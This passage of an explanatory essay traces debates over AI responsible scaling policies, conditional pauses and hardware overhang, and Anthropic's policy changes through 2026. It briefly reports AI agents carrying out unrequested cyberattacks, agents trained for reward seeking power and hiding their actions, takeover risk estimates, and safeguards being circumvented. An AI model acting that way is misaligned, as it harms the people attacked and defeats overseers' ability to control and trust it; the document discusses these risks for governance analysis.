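Hubinger wanted companies to adopt RSPs first and governments then to make them compulsory. He thought governments were good at dealing with cases where 80% of an industry has accepted a standard and the other 20% is charging ahead. He also expected companies to give up possible future profits more readily than present ones, so he thought it best to get their agreement before the strict conditions applied. And he did not believe that political influence runs out with use, arguing that US presidents who get laws through Congress find it easier to get the next ones through.

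He called the demand for a pause "nebulous" because its supporters rarely said when the pause should end. If they had a condition in mind, they could campaign for companies to write it into their RSPs. If they wanted a permanent stop, he sympathised but did not think it realistic yet. One commenter proposed ending the pause once scientists had a much clearer idea of how to build AGI without a large risk of extinction. Nobody could turn that into a test yet, so a demand for a pause had to remain somewhat vague.

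Another commenter defended the six-month pause proposed in the March letter. They did not expect the next generation of models to cause extinction, but they didn't trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk below 1% for each tenfold increase in computing power. A 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Hubinger said he would be very surprised if the next generation carried a substantial risk of extinction. If it did, he thought "we've mostly already lost", because no adequate regulation was close to ready.

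Critics feared that a weak policy would use up the opportunity for a strong one. A commenter under Karnofsky's post thought the UK Government wanted something substantial to show voters, and might accept a mild solution from companies and move on. Wasil added that respected groups make a moratorium less realistic by calling it unrealistic. Campos expected companies to lobby for undemanding RSPs, and he thought policymakers would struggle to tell these from demanding ones because the difference lay in details that nobody had quantified. He also asked for an example, from any industry, of a safety framework that had improved substantially within about five years; aviation had taken decades and many crashes. Remmelt Ellen, who wanted scaling to stop, later wrote that RSPs supported regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

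Karnofsky argued that a conditional pause could attract a broad coalition. People who found catastrophic AI risks farfetched, expected safety research to keep up, or cared most about keeping the United States ahead would not support an immediate pause, but he thought they should all be able to support one under stated conditions. Once people agreed that some conditions would justify stopping, they could argue about adding more. He expected governments to treat industry policies as a minimum if there was political support for going further, and if there wasn't, he thought conditional pauses were better than nothing. Campos objected to Karnofsky's description of RSPs as a "robustly good compromise", since the people on one side of the supposed compromise had just strongly opposed them.

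Neither side had much evidence. Lawmaking by American presidents is only loosely comparable to regulating a new technology, and the critics were also guessing that the window for action was closing. The dispute depends heavily on how much time there was, because a plan to start with weak rules and strengthen them later needs several rounds of legislation. Hubinger expected many opportunities to legislate as AI grew in economic importance.

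In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Habryka and Greenblatt discussed whether Anthropic would finish the policy it had started. Greenblatt called the policy an IOU on the most important questions, since the company had not yet defined ASL-4. He gave a 60% chance that Anthropic would produce ASL-4 tests and some specific protections within two years, provided that no model reached ASL-3 in that time. Habryka thought this was about right but worried about the other 40%, in which the policy would have relieved the pressure on Anthropic even though the company had not delivered what it promised. He feared that by then so many safety researchers would depend on good relations with AI companies that their objections would carry no weight.

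Greenblatt advised people to withhold full endorsement and keep up the pressure. He also wanted employees of AI companies to write down in advance the conditions under which they would resign publicly, so that they would not keep finding reasons to stay. He expected the Long-Term Benefit Trust, ARC Evals and some Anthropic staff to hold the company to its commitments. Habryka was less hopeful. Elsewhere, he doubted that the existing commitments could ever cause a pause, because although some were burdensome, he could not imagine Anthropic wanting to continue but being unable to meet them.

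Greenblatt also ranked RSPs below a "hardcore" pause but considerably above a weak one. In his ideal pause, the world would first stop making advanced AI chips for a while, then stop improving algorithms, and only then stop scaling, perhaps for 20 years.

### Hardware overhang

Greenblatt's ideal pause would start with chips, preventing the build-up of computing power that made Christiano doubtful about a pause in the West alone. Ellen thought the overhang argument had "poor grounding" and that researchers had weakened efforts to restrict AI companies by repeating it. He argued that investment in chips depends on companies scaling their models, so a pause would slow hardware too. He also wrote that there was no historical analogue, citing a study from December 2023.

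That study, AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for cases where something external halted a technology while its main input kept improving, and the technology then caught up rapidly. It covered several hundred graphs from a database with 135 entries and from 21 case studies.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, during which engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first took the record. The record then improved very fast for two years but didn't quite return to its earlier trend. Few people had put much money into breaking it, and a more important technology would probably have received jet engines sooner. A later discussion under *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* raised the US navy between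 the world wars as another possible case, but no other great power's navy showed the same pattern.

AI Impacts suggested several reasons for the lack of examples. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled workers leave a field that has been stopped. AI companies also buy a large share of the relevant chips, so chip development would probably slow during a pause, as Ellen argued. AI Impacts concluded that overhang was still plausible and worth considering, but that people shouldn't treat it as the most likely result of a pause.

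Ellen's claim is therefore slightly too strong, and the evidence doesn't fit Christiano's case exactly. The study covered a hypothetical worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities, whereas Christiano discussed a pause in the West. Developers elsewhere would still buy chips, so demand would fall less. A reader of the study also pointed out that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, while AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper. This would make AI more prone to overhang than the historical cases.

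*Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2024) argues that people who mention overhang often don't say what they think follows from it. They may mean that a pause would do net harm, or only that it would help less than it seems to. Christiano had called the effects of a Western pause ambiguous, which is closer to the weaker claim, and the historical record gives little reason to make the stronger one.

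Karnofsky also took overhang seriously. He feared that a temporary ban on large training runs might end in "extraordinarily fast progress" and a more intense international race. But he thought, with very low confidence, that a moratorium passed by the US Congress, with broad public support and no limits on hardware, would probably be good because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the threat. He thought it would be a bad idea to pause through an executive order that was patchily enforced, had no effect on hardware and would probably be overturned by the next president.

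## What became of the pause commitments and the regulation, 2024 to 2026

Other AI companies copied Anthropic, as supporters of RSPs had hoped. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and by early 2026 eleven companies besides Anthropic had one. That count comes from *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

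Meanwhile, Anthropic made its own promise easier to escape. Its first policy had allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state acting recklessly. Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, extended the exception to ordinary competitors. If another leading developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It reasoned that its models would then add little to the danger. If it did lower them, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

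This was close to the clause that METR had suggested in 2023 and Campos had attacked. Williams and Freund point out that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. It was also in a footnote, which may help explain why so many people later felt misled.

### A threshold that nobody could confirm

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. Its models had started to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though no test had shown that the risk was high. More than nine months later, Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that compelling evidence was still missing, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. Anthropic added that by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

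Activating the protections anyway was cautious, and it fits Christiano's view that a good policy should classify nearly all unsafe systems as unsafe. The thresholds were also supposed to persuade other people. Anthropic had hoped to reach one, publish its evidence and use it to press governments and competitors to act, but "we can't rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for doing so.

The activation didn't test the commitment to pause, because Anthropic could put the protections in place at a reasonable cost. Karnofsky, who had joined the company full-time in January 2025, thought the policy deserved credit for some of them. Anthropic had built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Keeping them running took work from many departments with other priorities, and he doubted Anthropic would have done all this without something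 like an RSP.

He was less satisfied with the security work. Staff had disagreed about whether ASL-3 security meant stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the model weights, a goal he considered unrealistic in the time available. He also worried that the company had neglected more ordinary security because it was focused on protecting the weights.

Habryka doubted that even the classifiers were a success. He believed that someone could get around the safeguards of almost any model with about ten hours of effort, and that this would barely delay anyone seriously trying to build a biological weapon. He admitted he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

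### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its responsible scaling policy with version 3.0. Under the old policy, Anthropic had publicly promised not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe until the company's safety measures made the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language and the implied promise to pause.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections. The old policy also required, at a higher safety level, security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights, but the new one only recommends it. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future protections that it could lower if competitors were lax, and it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do the same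 or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- The tests had proved ambiguous, as they had with biological weapons.
- Governments had moved slowly. Policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had gained little traction at the federal level in the United States.
- One company probably could not achieve the protections needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

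Anthropic could have solved the last problem by defining ASL-4 so that compliance was easy, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 before it trained its first ASL-3 model. In February 2026 it wrote that its higher levels were still largely undefined.

To compensate, Anthropic added two kinds of document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because its models add little to the risk that others already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one of these goals in October,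 when it completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, ahead of a January 2027 target.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, keeps this structure. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument, which supported an exception in 2023, is now the basis of the policy. Anthropic promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

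### Whether Anthropic had broken a promise

Karnofsky led the rewrite and had been pushing for it for about a year. He wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs. He had wanted RSPs to make companies work urgently on protections, test practices that regulators could adopt, and build agreement about the risks, none of which required an ironclad commitment.

He also argued that the old policy rewarded the wrong behaviour. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have had to slow down or pause on its own, potentially for years, with little visible benefit to the public. He had felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models hadn't reached those thresholds, or that the protections were on track. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the temptation to make them.

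He expected that a pause by Anthropic alone would make the company look deluded and encourage its rivals, some of which were not far behind. He did not rule one out, and had privately written down circumstances that might call for one, but he had very little confidence that he could turn them into a good commitment.

Karnofsky's account of his aims is believable, since METR's original proposal had an escape clause and he presented conditional pauses as a route to regulation in his 2023 essay. But Anthropic said explicitly in its first policy that it would pause, and Karnofsky conceded that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

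Habryka replied that it was much more than an impression. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. Some had said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the weights from state-backed hackers. He had told them that this level of security was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. He did not fault Karnofsky, whose statements he had found consistent, but he considered the new policy a meaningful breach of a promise.

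Habryka's main evidence was an old exchange in which Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger replied that he had meant only that the policy clearly stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. This is a fair reading of his words, but it removes most of the reassurance that people took from them. Hubinger also said that people should now have less confidence in the case for RSPs, because it had always depended on regulation following, which he now thought extremely unlikely. Another earlier defender told Habryka that his perspective on RSPs had "aged better than mine", but still disagreed with significant parts of what he wrote.

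Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should be held to account for breaking its promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, took much the same view. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it needed to, but argued that the company had made future trust harder between companies and between companies and governments.

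Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first and became more positive as they studied it. They thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They believed a pause would have been a credible warning, and they did not expect a report admitting high risk to cause the same reaction. They also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without adding anything in return. They wrote that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be pushing harder for strong regulation. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow.

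### The laws that followed

Christiano's support for RSPs depended heavily on the claim that they would make regulation easier, and there is some evidence that they did. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all call on leading developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Both Anthropic and the GovAI authors trace these requirements partly to RSPs.

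But the laws took little from RSPs beyond the duty to have a policy. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that no regulation had come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause under stated conditions. In his experience, policymakers cared enormously about whether a safety practice was feasible without unduly slowing the industry, so they found it much easier to require what companies already did. Hubinger and Karnofsky had hoped regulation would build on company practice in this way, but the companies had never practised pausing.

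There is no sign that a law had filled this gap by December 2026. On 13 November, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) still urged people to lobby California for a law or executive order that would impose a pause or a drastic slowdown. Jurkovic thought lobbying Washington would be promising only after an incident roughly ten times worse than any so far. Two weeks later, Amodei was still asking for a law that would let the government block dangerous training runs and releases.

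Anthropic had drafted its own federal bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger in some ways than a competing proposal, the Frontier Act, and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

### The threshold of November 2026

Under version 3.4, the most serious threshold concerns AI that does AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal AI progress in one year, plausibly because of automation. For example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined yearly gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and the doubled rate would make it 81-fold (9 × 9).

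METR reviewed two parts of the Risk Report that Anthropic published in August 2026. In the first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the danger that models would act against their developer's wishes. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

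The second was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's confidential figures, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it, but they could not be sure, even with a numerical threshold and access to private data.

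Five days later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's newsroom or policy pages. The policy's response does not include a pause, only security research, detailed records of AI development, tests of the models' alignment and reports open to outside review.

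The old policy would probably have called for a pause. The threshold derives from an older one. Karnofsky had written in February that Anthropic would have had to slow down or pause on its own at that older threshold, because it had no plausible way of getting the required security in time. The company could still have invoked its escape clause. It might also have been slower to declare the threshold met, which is the distortion Karnofsky had complained about. The commitment was gone by the time this happened, although this was the kind of situation for which people had wanted an RSP in 2023.

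Anthropic then slowed down a little, voluntarily. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had called for slower progress because AI was accelerating its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for. He still thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. This argument works better against the six-month pause proposed in the March 2023 letter than against Christiano's conditional pause, which would have started only when dangerous abilities appeared.

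On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei again wanted to slow AI development but called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead described the measure as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

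Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed these steps but estimated that the training delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, which he thought was slightly too low, because Anthropic's other research would continue. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration, he expected it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He wanted a pause on AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to industry self-regulation and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

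### Christiano's position in 2026

Christiano led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and then returned to the Alignment Research Center. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He stressed that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

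He gave two main reasons. The first was that full automation of AI research could be several months to several years away, and there might be more algorithmic progress in the six months after that than in nearly a decade. The second was that developers train their agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thought recent incidents showed that this danger was no longer theoretical. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

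He sounded more alarmed in November. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. Patel describes this in the introduction as AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano said the risk of a takeover in that year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. The first figure may not be much higher than his September estimate of 4%, which is also closer to 10% than to 1% when compared by ratio.

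Patel says Christiano also wanted companies to stop improving their algorithms until their weights and research secrets were safe from theft. If China stole the technology during a rapid acceleration, the companies could no longer risk slowing down, even if their models were visibly going wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, mentions three lectures in which Christiano gave the same message.

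Christiano's view of the present danger had changed most since 2023. In 2023 he thought that a company with a good enough plan could defensibly continue, and that an immediate pause was best only in an ideal world. Now he wanted companies to stop an important part of their work at once. The target of the pause had also changed. In 2023 he discussed limits on large training runs, on the growth of effective computing power and, in the ideal case, on hardware. A pause on algorithms alone would leave chip production running, as would the Western pause that he had feared might create an overhang.

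The structure of Christiano's argument is much the same, however. In 2023 he wrote that developers would have to pause at some point if their protections did not improve. In 2026 he concluded that this point had come, and he named the protection that would end the pause. He still believed that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination.

Christiano's September statement addresses how much one company can do alone, the central question in version 3.0, though it mentions neither version 3.0 nor RSPs. He wrote that developers have a lot of power to improve the situation unilaterally, including by slowing development "as necessary". He asked the rest of the world to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.
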